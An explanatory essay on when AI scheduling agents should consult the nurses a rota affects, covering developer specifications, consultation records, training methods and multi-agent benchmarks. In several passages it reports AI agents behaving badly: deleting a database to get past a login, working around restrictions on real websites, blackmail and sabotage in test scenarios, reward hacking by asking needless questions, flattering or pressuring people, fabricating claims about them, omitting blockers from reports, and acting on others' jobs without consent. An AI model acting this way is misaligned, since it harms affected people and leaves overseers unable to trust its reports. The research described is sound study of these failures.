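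Anthropic's advice on when to stop is aimed at the same people. On long tasks, waiting for a human can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or making its choices reversible. It should take special care before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic also counts unneeded check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. A hospital should be careful about how an agent applies that to the nurses, because even when the manager's wishes are already clear, a check-in may be the only chance a nurse gets to say anything.

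The constitution's standard of acting as a good professional would doesn't settle whether an agent should win buy-in itself, because good professionals differ on whose job that is. One could argue that the standard covers consultation implicitly, since a good human scheduler would ask the nurse before taking away her early shifts. But in some hospitals, a good scheduler would send the rota to the manager and regard the rest as the manager's job.

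### Human control in Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model has to accept being shut down, and if it can finish a task only by working around a rule, it should let the task fail. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

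This ranking would have helped at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a database to get past a login problem. It would also help once a hospital has a consultation rule. If the rota is due on Monday and the nurses have until Wednesday to comment, an agent that ranks rules above completion will miss the deadline and report the conflict, while one that puts finishing first may decide that the comments can wait. But the ranking can't create the rule, because "human control" over a scheduling agent normally means control by the people entitled to direct or stop it, and the nurses aren't among them.

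### Why precedence does not decide who should be heard

Agents in organizations often have several principals. For example, a ward manager may want less overtime, while the head of nursing limits consecutive nights and the finance director caps spending on temporary staff. Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to put one user in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) formalizes such situations, including the principals' different levels of authority, which instructions take precedence, and limits on what each principal may see.

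A precedence rule ranks the principals, and when their instructions conflict, the agent follows the instruction from the highest-ranked one. If the manager wants four nights in a row and the head of nursing allows only three, the agent plans for three. The rule is clear, quick to apply and easy to audit.

If the 12 nurses are at the bottom of the ranking and one of them objects to the draft, the agent follows the manager, just as it would have if she had agreed or said nothing. When instructions conflict, the outcome depends only on the highest-ranked one, so nothing that anyone lower down says can change it. An agent with only a precedence rule could therefore ask the nurses for their views, but the consultation would be a sham.

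Giving the nurses a higher rank would be the wrong fix. If each nurse outranked the manager on her own shifts, she would have a veto, so the agent would need her consent rather than just having to consult her. If all 12 had equal rank, the agent would have 12 conflicting requests for the same Friday and no way to choose between them.

The agent could instead weigh everyone's interests, but it can't work out whom to ask from the weights either. Suppose the manager values rota A at 10 and rota B at 8, and the agent gives a nurse's losses half the weight of the manager's gains. It guesses from her records that she would lose 2 under A and 1 under B. A then scores 9 (10 − 0.5 × 2) and B scores 7.5, so the agent picks A. In fact she would lose a nursery place under A, a loss of 9, so A's true score is 5.5 and B is better. The weight was the same in both calculations, and the agent could have corrected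 its guess only by asking the nurse.

An organization needs one rule that names who makes a decision and another that lists whose views that person must have before the decision counts. On a hospital ward, for example, the manager has the final say over the rota, but the agent doesn't accept her instruction to publish it until the nurses have had a chance to comment.

Limits on access to information can make consultation impossible. If the real reason for the new rota is a confidential merger of two wards, the agent can't honestly explain the problem to the nurses, but it shouldn't invent another reason. It can ask the manager to release enough information for it to ask the nurses a meaningful question, or it can tell them that part of the reason is confidential. If neither is possible, it should notify the nurses of the new rota and not call this a consultation.

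### A norm for the ward rota

A hospital could extend OpenAI's idea of a scope record to cover the people a change affects. The thresholds in the following example are guesses that a real ward would need to adjust.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected groups | The 12 nurses. Other staff who plan around the ward's shifts, such as the physiotherapist. Patients, whom the minimum staffing levels protect |
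| Trigger | The change removes a shift that a nurse works regularly, adds nights or weekends, or moves a start or finish time by more than an hour. The agent adds up all changes since it last consulted her |
| Form | Consultation when a change meets the trigger. Consent before anyone moves to permanent nights. Notification of everything else |
| Permission to contact | The agent may message the affected groups about their own shifts and the draft rota. It may not pass on private reasons or discuss other wards |
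| Deadline | Seven days for replies, with a reminder on the fifth day to anyone who stands to lose most. The manager decides within four more days, or the current pattern continues |
| Exceptions | A shift that starts within 24 hours and has too few staff. The agent fills that shift only, from the on-call list, and tells everyone affected within a day |
| Who decides | The ward manager. A nurse can appeal to the head of nursing |
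| Staff time | No more than four hours of nurses' time a month |
| Log | The draft, whom the agent asked and when, each objection, what the agent checked, the decision and reasons, and what changed as a result |
| Expiry | Six months, unless the manager and nurses renew the record |

The record includes permission to contact colleagues because of OpenAI's rule about messaging them. Without that permission, an agent that respects its scope would have no right to send the message, even after reading the rest of the record.

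The running total in the trigger deals with a problem that came up under the European directive, where an agent could make a large change through many small ones. The table shows how the record would handle this and other cases.

| Change | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A nurse's one-off extra shift moves from Wednesday to Thursday | Notifies her |
| A nurse loses all her regular early shifts | Consults her and shows the whole ward the draft |
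| The early shift starts 25 minutes sooner in January, again in February and again in March | Notifies the nurses of the first two changes, but consults them before the third, because the total reaches 75 minutes |
| Two nurses call in sick at 6 p.m. for a shift at 9 p.m. | Fills the shift and tells people afterward, without touching the rest of the month |

The limit on staff time works like the maximum cost in OpenAI's record. If all 12 nurses spend 15 minutes on the monthly draft, they use three of the four hours allowed, which leaves one hour for 12 more questions of five minutes each. Once that hour is used, the agent has to save its smaller proposals for next month's draft, but it must not skip a consultation that the trigger requires. If required consultations alone exceed four hours, the agent is proposing too many changes and should withdraw some.

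The record doesn't include everything. In the first row, the nurse might have an exam on Thursday that it doesn't list, and the agent would only notify her of the move. She could at least complain before Thursday. If the log shows that changes below the trigger keep drawing complaints, the manager should lower the trigger.

Because the log records who objected to what, a manager could also use it against a nurse at her next appraisal. The hospital could hide names from the manager wherever they don't matter, but a nurse who needs her early shifts back can't stay anonymous, and on a ward of 12 the manager can often guess who objected.

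### Who can switch the norm off

Suppose the manager again tells the agent to change the rota and not tell the nurses. Whether her instruction overrides the record depends on who wrote the record. In OpenAI's chain of command, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and the hospital would count as the developer if it built the scheduling application on OpenAI's models. If the hospital wrote the record into the application, the manager could not override it and would have to ask whoever maintains it for an exemption. She could cancel the record with a new instruction if she had typed it in herself as a user.

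Precedence therefore has a limited use in consultation. It can't determine whom the agent should consult, but it can prevent someone who finds a consultation rule inconvenient from overriding it. A small clinic may not have this protection, because the manager who uses the agent may also have configured it.

A hospital could go further and have its scheduling system block publication of any rota that meets the trigger until seven days after the nurses received the draft. This would work even if the agent misread or ignored the record. Similarly, OpenAI wanted scopes in a structured form partly so that a platform could validate and enforce them. Software can check dates and whether messages exist, but it is much worse at checking whether the agent's question was fair or whether the manager read the replies.

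### Fixed rules and judgment

Fixed rules are useful partly because people can check them. A nurse can count seven days and see whether a regular shift has been removed, but she can't tell whether the agent weighed her interests well. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI gave a similar reason for writing down defaults: a model could in theory derive many of them from broader principles, but doing so on the fly would be impractical and make its behavior less predictable.

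Rules also protect the nurses from errors in the agent's estimates. Unlike the expected-value rule, a trigger based on regular shifts doesn't require the agent to guess how many people would accept a change.

But an agent can follow a rule and miss its purpose. An agent that follows the record to the letter could move every start time by 59 minutes without consulting anyone. Or it might consult a nurse who has been asking for months to lose her early shifts, and so make her wait another 11 days. Anthropic's constitution also warns that a model that learns to follow a narrow rule even where the rule serves nobody may come to see itself as something that protects itself first and helps people second. For this reason, Anthropic generally prefers judgment and keeps firm rules for cases where errors would have severe consequences, judgment may not be reliable enough, or people would have an incentive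 to manipulate the model.

Consultation on a ward meets some of those conditions. Most mistakes are not catastrophic, but the manager often has an incentive to skip the step, and nobody has shown that agents can reliably judge other people's acceptance. This favors a compromise in which the rule sets a minimum. The agent may use its judgment to consult more than the record requires, within the limit on staff time, but not less. If it thinks a required consultation is pointless, as with the nurse who wants to lose her early shifts, it can suggest that the manager and the nurse agree to waive it. This will sometimes waste people's time, but the limit caps the waste at four hours a month.

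Hard examples can convey some of what a rule leaves out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have overdetermined answers, so neither the model nor a reader learns what to do in a difficult case. An example of an agent secretly taking away a nurse's holidays would have the same defect. A more useful example would be a rota that helps nine nurses a little and hurts one a lot, when the manager is on leave and overtime is rising. The hospital could explain that the agent should draft the rota, send the question and wait, because overtime costs money but endangers nobody. It could add that the agent should act sooner if staffing on any shift fell below the minimum.

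### What the developer, the employer and the team should write

OpenAI and Anthropic can't know how many nurses a ward has or which shifts matter to them, so developers shouldn't try to specify when an agent must consult people. They can instead write norms that should hold in any workplace. An agent should tell its principal about serious harm to other people that the principal may not have noticed. It should never present a finished decision as open, report a prediction as somebody's view, or treat silence as consent. Since OpenAI forbids unrequested messages to colleagues, a developer could also ask the agent to point out when consultation would help and request permission for it. These norms would supply much of what specifications lack without giving agents general permission to contact people.

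The employer has to make the decisions that need authority over the whole organization. It knows which laws and agreements require consultation, who may see which information, and who hears appeals. It should also define emergencies, because a manager who is late with a rota will be tempted to call the delay an emergency. It should put the minimum triggers for consultation where a ward manager can't remove them.

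The rest is better left to the team. Nurses know whether an hour's change to a start time matters more than a lost weekend, whether they would rather answer messages or talk at a meeting, and who can speak for the night staff. A team could lower the trigger for consultation but not raise it above the employer's minimum, because otherwise seven nurses with flexible lives might vote away the protection of the five whose lives are less flexible.

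Asking a team about such a record in the abstract could repeat Boston's mistake. The hospital could instead apply the draft record to the last three months of rota changes and show the nurses which changes would have led to a consultation, which to a notification, and how many hours they would have spent answering. A nurse who sees that losing her early shifts would have counted as minor can then object before the agent starts work.

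## Training agents to consult

A hospital can give its agent a written norm for when to consult the nurses, but the agent may still follow it badly, because its behavior depends on its training as well as its instructions. Developers can teach the norm by collecting demonstrations, such as transcripts in which an agent sends nurses a draft and waits for their replies, and training the model to produce similar ones. They can also give a model the norm, have it criticize and rewrite answers accordingly, and then train on the improved versions. A third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

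Researchers combined these methods in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They first trained a model on synthetic documents about the rules in a constitution. Next they generated answers with the constitution in view, discarded those whose content or reasoning didn't fit it, and trained on the rest with the constitution removed, so that the model would learn to follow the rules without seeing them. Finally, a judge model scored its answers against the constitution during 60 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer could use the same process to teach a model a consultation norm.

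### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes much of the training material, including documents about the constitution, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such material helps, using fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 demonstrations of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the demonstrations also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

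Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, reduced the rate to about 1 percent. Most of that reduction came from giving Claude the relevant part of the constitution and having it rewrite each answer. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent.

If this holds for consultation, transcripts of an agent messaging nurses won't be enough. The transcripts should also explain why the agent asks, for example because a nurse may have childcare duties that the records don't mention. But the same method may work less well for consultation, because almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, whereas whether to take up a nurse's time is a matter of judgment.

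The evidence on training with documents is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the benefits of training on documents lasted through reinforcement learning. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on documents about AIs that behave badly, then trained both on reasoning tasks. On average, the two models did about equally well in tests of agents' conduct. The two studies used different documents, and OpenAI left out safety training, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

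OpenAI has had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small number of conversations to the training that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one with the same amount of training. Training on these traits only in health conversations also improved behavior in other fields. An agent that learned to consult people about rotas might therefore also do it better for office moves, although consulting the people affected was not one of the traits trained.

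OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target to train toward and test against. One reason it gives for models missing that target is that a model can produce the right output in training for the wrong reason. An agent might learn to message nurses because messages tended to come before high scores, and then message them even when no reply could change anything.

Training on good documents also can't make up for a bad reward. If the training tasks encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what was intended, Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that training on documents does not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehavior.

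### Training models to ask clarifying questions

The research closest to consultation trains models to ask users what they want. Standard training discourages such questions because it scores each reply immediately, and a question looks less helpful than an answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scored each reply after continuing the conversation for a few turns, with a second language model playing the user. The score depended on whether the user's task succeeded, how much text the conversation took and how engaging a judge model found it.

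The trained model, which had 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), did 18.5 percent better on writing, coding and mathematics tasks than the same model with instructions to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and saved 10.4 percent of their time compared with the original model. But it also asked more when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but the share of clear questions it rightly answered without asking fell from 90 to 72 percent.

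Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained an agent with rewards and penalties for the questions it asked. They made programming and research requests vague and had a simulated user answer the agent's questions. The agent lost 0.1 points for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would make the user do extra work, such as inspecting code. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. Separate rewards covered the task itself and the user's preferences, such as wanting all questions at the start. The table gives scores out of 100 for finding the right part of a program.

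| | Task score | Sessions that took little effort from the user | Sessions that followed the user's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Reward for the task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding only the task made the agent worse at following people's preferences, while the other two rewards lowered the task score by just half a point. The agent also learned when to ask questions, doing so in every session with a vague request but seldom when the request was precise.

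Coding agents often lack information that only the user has. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from real software problems and trained a small model to ask for them. They rewarded the model for questions that were specific to the problem, not redundant, answerable by the user, and aimed at the kinds of information that most affect success.

| | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
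|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full description from the start | 41.6% | 0 |

Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4 percent, barely above the rate with no questions at all. On the ward, the agent would make the same kind of mistake if it asked a nurse which rota minimizes overtime, which she can't know, instead of which shifts she can't work.

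An agent may also discover that it needs help only after it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions hidden by annotators. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39 percent, the best result among four models from early 2026.

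Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questioning by combining the share of gaps it resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves 80 percent of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8 percent of them relevant, scores 14.5 percent. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning based on this score improved both its questions and its results, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

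### When the agent already has the right answer

These methods reward an agent for asking questions that help it find the right answer. Consultation can be worthwhile even when the agent already has the right answer, so the same rewards could train it not to consult anyone.

The problem is easiest to see in the reward that Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use for each question. It measures how far the user's reply raises a fixed model's confidence in the correct answer:

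reward = 0.3 × (ln P₁ − ln P₀)

P₀ is the model's confidence without the reply, P₁ is its confidence with the reply, and ln is the natural logarithm. The agent gets about 0.21 for a reply that raises confidence from 40 to 80 percent. It gets another 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one or for failing to ask about an ambiguous one. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87 percent of ambiguous questions on financial tables and 26 percent of clear ones.

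In the earlier ward example, the manager's request was clear and the agent's draft rota was probably right. Consulting the nurses raised the chance that the rota was right from 95 to 97 percent, and the chance that they would adopt it from 50 to 80 percent. If the agent's confidence rises by the same two points, it gains about 0.006 for that rise and nothing for the higher chance of adoption, but loses 0.3 for consulting when the request was clear.

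If the developer based the reward on the chance that the rota is both right and adopted, the reward would rise from 0.006 to about 0.15. The developer would also have to drop the penalty for asking about clear requests, and could replace it with a penalty for taking up the nurses' time.

Consultation also differs from clarification in whose goals count. In clarification training, the agent tries to discover a goal that the simulated user already knows. In consultation, a nurse may want something that conflicts with the manager's goal, and an agent rewarded for getting closer to the manager's goal could treat her objection as a distraction.

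No published study appears to have trained an agent to consult affected parties about a decision. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes training with simulated people who are cooperative, vague or emotional, but they are all users. *DiscernBench* (2026) includes hidden harm to other people, but it tests agents instead of training them, and the agents can cooperate, refuse or escalate but not ask the people who would be harmed. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral model draws out each side's interests in a negotiation. That is closer to listening to nurses, but the nurses are not negotiating a deal that needs their agreement.

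Current agents may need training to consult because, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues, they lack an explicit model of whom they serve, whom their actions might affect and what they owe each.

### A training episode for the ward rota

A developer could adapt the existing methods by simulating what happens after the agent publishes the rota. One episode might go like this:

1. A program creates a ward with 12 nurses, their contracts and leave records, and 90 hours of overtime a month. The agent receives the manager's request to reduce overtime and the hospital's consultation record.
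2. The program gives some nurses facts and objections that the agent can't see. One can't collect her child after a late shift. Another knows that Thursday handovers run late. A third wants to keep her Fridays and will call any new rota unsafe. The program also sets what each nurse would lose under different rotas, and whether she would swap shifts, complain or put up with it.
3. The agent drafts a rota. It can publish the draft, notify the nurses, ask some or all of them for their views, or suggest a trial to the manager.
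4. A language model writes the nurses' replies. The nurse with childcare mentions it only if the agent shows her the new shifts or asks a specific question about them.
5. The agent reports the objections to a simulated manager, who changes the rota or keeps it.
6. The program simulates three months of work. Nurses who can't work their shifts or resent them swap back, and the overtime returns.
7. The agent receives its reward. It gains a point for each hour of overtime that the ward actually saves, and loses points for staff time and for what the nurses lose. It also pays a penalty for lying, contacting people without permission or skipping a required consultation.

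In step 6, fixed rules should determine what the nurses do. If a language model decided instead, the agent could learn which phrases make that model comply. The model might also drift from its role, as Boresta and colleagues' simulated clinic staff did.

The developer should include some episodes in which nobody objects, or in which two nurses call in sick just before a night shift, so that the agent also learns when to act without asking. Sun and colleagues similarly mixed precise requests with vague ones. The nurse who calls the rota unsafe should sometimes be right, or the agent will learn to ignore people with something to lose.

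### How an agent could game each reward

Suppose the draft rota would save 40 hours of overtime a month. If the agent publishes it at once, the nurses undo half the saving by swapping shifts. Genuine consultation delays the rota by two weeks and reduces the saving to 36 hours a month, but the nurses then undo only a tenth of it. The table compares four ways the agent could behave under different rewards. All figures are invented.

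| What the agent does | Valid rota published | Replies collected | Nurses who say yes | Hours saved over three months, minus staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Yes | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Shows each nurse the draft once and reports her objections | Yes | 12 | 9 | 77 |
| Asks each nurse 30 questions and reports her objections | Yes | 360 | 7 | 50 |
| Flatters the nurses into agreeing and changes nothing | Yes | 12 | 12 | 46 |

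**Rewarding only task completion** scores all four agents equally, so even a small penalty for slowness would favor publishing at once. Developers have good reasons for such penalties. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent, describes one that encourages quick solutions to easy requests. On the ward, a similar penalty would teach the agent not to consult the nurses.

The remedy is to count the task as complete only if people are still using the rota months later. Wu and colleagues' results partly support this, since rewards based on later turns worked better than immediate ones. But those rewards covered only a few turns ahead. Over three simulated months, it would be harder to tell which of the agent's actions earned the reward.

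**Rewarding consultation** favors the agent that asks 360 questions. Models have already found easy ways to earn rewards for asking. Without a check on redundancy, Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model asked about facts it already had. *InfoPO* (2026) warns of "open-question reward hacking", in which a model asks things like "Could you tell me more?" to get long replies. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, point out that an overly helpful simulated user encourages this by giving full answers even to vague questions. Their simulated user gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

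Rewarding an agent for questions that a judge model rates highly isn't enough either. When Deng and colleagues did this, a customer-service agent's success rate fell from 15.4 percent without questions to 13.2 percent. Rewarding the agent for gaining information about the user's goal raised the rate to 17.8 percent, with fewer than half as many questions.

Training should therefore give the agent no reward for asking and penalize it for the time that replies take. Sun and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this. When they removed the penalty for difficult questions, the agent asked more and more of them. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants to respond to numerical penalties, which suggests that a hospital could set its own penalty for using nurses' time. If the penalty is too high, though, the agent will go back to asking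 nobody.

**Rewarding agents for approval** encourages flattery and pressure, such as telling a nurse that all her colleagues have agreed. Research that Boresta and colleagues cite found that models trained on human feedback tend to adapt their answers to users' stated views. Judge models can also reward appearances. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a judge model scoring helpfulness rated a polished but incorrect program above a reply that asked what the user needed. A reward based on later turns of the conversation scored the question higher.

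The developer should score the agent on what the simulated nurses do after working the rota, not on what they say about the agent. If the agent needs a reward before then, the program could check whether each nurse would accept the rota after seeing only a plain comparison of her old and new shifts, so that a charming message wouldn't raise the reward. The penalty for lying would cover false claims about colleagues, which the program can check against its own records. Training on honesty may also help, since Jagadeesh and colleagues' model also became less sycophantic. But none of these studies tested whether an agent would pressure people who depend on its decision.

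**Rewarding hours saved** looks best in the table, but like the expected-value rule, it fails if the nurses are afraid to resist. If all 12 work whatever rota they get, publishing at once saves 120 hours, while consulting first saves only 86 after subtracting the hours lost to delay, concessions and staff time. An agent that can change the scheduling system might learn to switch off shift swaps so that nurses have to work the rota they get.

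This is why the episode's score also subtracts what the nurses lose. If losing childcare counts as 40 hours and consultation prevents the loss, publishing at once scores 80 points and consulting first scores 86. But the result depends on how many hours the loss counts for, and at 30 the agent would publish without asking. The developer should also keep the swap system outside the agent's control. There is no direct evidence yet that these remedies work.

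All these rewards depend on simulated nurses behaving somewhat like real ones. When Sun and colleagues tested their agent with 33 people who had programming experience, participants said it asked about the right number of questions in 79 percent of sessions. But it asked more difficult questions than the untrained model, and some participants complained that it asked too many questions or that its questions were generic. Before training an agent, a developer could check whether the simulation predicts which shifts nurses on a real ward swapped back after past rota changes.

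## Testing agents among several stakeholders

A developer who has trained an agent to consult people has to check that it also does so in new situations. Most current tests of agents with several stakeholders use other agents as the stakeholders, so they can't show how an agent would treat a nurse. But they show how a concern can get lost when several agents share a job. This could easily happen on a ward if one agent drafted the rota, another checked staffing levels and a third published the rota.

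### Concerns that get lost in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a consulting proposal for a scenario that resembled a case US regulators had brought against a company, such as one over discriminatory lending. In the other two, they programmed a news recommender whose most popular articles were often false and a tool that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

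With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. When a model graded the ethics of the work from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals counted as ethical. Among the proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points.

In the consulting teams, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections tended not to consider ethics. Some agents with broader roles emailed their concerns to colleagues, who ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. Nurses' objections could disappear in the same way if one agent collected them and another finished the rota.

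With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap in ethics almost closed for the proposals and the sepsis program but stayed the same for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues didn't find a similar gap with the two GPT models they tried, one of which could hardly follow the instructions for working in a team.

To find the cause, four of these researchers then compared one coding agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, *Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). On the sepsis task, the program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the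 agents had to choose between the two targets.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. On the news task, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a team of agents that handles one kind of decision well will handle another kind well.

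Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4 across the five models. However, the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, so it may have looked harder for neglect in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

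Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with the power to change anyone's files. Teams that did both caught about 32 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams.

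This suggests that a hospital with several scheduling agents should make one of them responsible for collecting objections and let it stop a rota from going out. But the safety lead in the experiment could find most problems by running the program on data it already had, while an agent collecting objections would have to contact people and wait for replies.

### Agents that work for different people

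The agents in those teams shared a goal, but the people affected by a decision often want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users' requests compete. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of 4 to 25 percent in teams of 16.

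Paliskara and colleagues also counted how often an agent stopped another user's job when that user's agent had neither agreed nor been notified. Of these measures, this one is the closest to consultation. The GPT and Qwen agents did it between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario in which it didn't. A test that scored only the group's result would therefore have favored agents that stopped other users' jobs without asking.

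An agent can avoid adding to the count just by giving notice, so the count doesn't distinguish notifying others from consulting them. A Claude model also judged whether the other agent had agreed, and the researchers didn't check these judgments against human ones, even though the Claude agents came out best.

Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment. A run counted as a success if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The agent had to tell the displaced patient about the change, but it got no credit for asking her first whether she could come another day. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when the researchers told every Opus 5 agent, among other things, not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to book them before ending the call. Without these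 instructions, the coordinator succeeded in 84.3 percent of runs.

In the setting most useful for designing consultations, a group shared a food order or travel booking, and one user had a special request. Among runs that ended in an order, the request was sent to the agent that placed it at least 94 percent of the time, but that agent had seen the request before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model. The order met the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the agent had seen it beforehand, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it hadn't.

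Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed Opus 5 runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73 percent of them succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without it. A hospital could easily do something similar by setting its scheduling system to block publication of a rota until the agent has opened every reply.

The researchers also looked for fabrications, claims about a person that the agent had no basis for. More than half of the Claude teams' runs in this setting contained at least one. On a ward, an agent might tell the manager that a nurse is happy to swap shifts when she never replied. Anyone testing consultation should compare the agent's report with what people actually wrote.

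### Conflicting advice and cautious decisions

An agent that listens to everyone may become too cautious to change anything. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CEO-BENCH, in which a model plays a chief executive moving money between business units. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing give it conflicting advice. Five models each attempted 13 scenarios once, and the most common failure was moving too little money, in 21 of the 65 attempts.

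In Dai and colleagues' averages, the models that were best at weighing the advice were generally also better at matching the size of the move to the situation. GPT-OSS-20B scored 81 on the first and 68 on the second, while Nemotron-9B scored 66 and 58. The averages don't show a trade-off between the two, although Dai and colleagues conclude that models which engage more deeply with conflicting views act more cautiously. If scheduling agents did behave that way, thorough consultation might produce a rota that nobody objects to but that doesn't reduce overtime.

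Whether the stronger or weaker models moved too little money varied by case. After one unit's market shrank by 35 percent, the two best models overall moved 11 and 15 percent of the money, and two weaker ones did better by moving 19 and 22 percent. In a case where money was tight, the same two weaker models moved only 6 and 7 percent, when moving 12 to 14 percent scored best. The five models were small or old by current standards. The prompt already included the advice, so the test didn't cover whether a model would have asked for it.

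### Permission and consultation in current tests

Developers' own tests mostly check whether agents exceed their permissions or cause damage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI described similar tests of GPT-6 Astra, it gave unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access as examples of improper actions. A scheduling agent could avoid all of these without contacting any nurses about the schedule.

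In two other tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent made these omissions much rarer. The same fault would be serious in a consultation, because an agent that couldn't reach three of the 12 nurses might report that it had consulted the ward.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The people who ran those websites were affected parties in tests they didn't know about. An agent needs messaging tools for a test of whether it consults people, so the test should run in a closed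 copy of the hospital's systems where no message can reach a real nurse.

The table shows what these tests cover, along with two benchmarks described earlier.

| Test | What it scores | Kind of checking it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Srinivasan and colleagues | Whether a team's work is as ethical or safe as a single agent's | None |
| Paliskara and colleagues, shared budget | The value of finished jobs, with takeovers counted separately | Notice to, or agreement from, other users' agents |
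| Paliskara and colleagues, clinic | Whether both patients get appointments | None, although the agent has to notify the displaced patient |
| CEO-BENCH | How well a plan uses advice the model already has | None |
| OpenAI's workplace tasks | Improper actions | Authorization |
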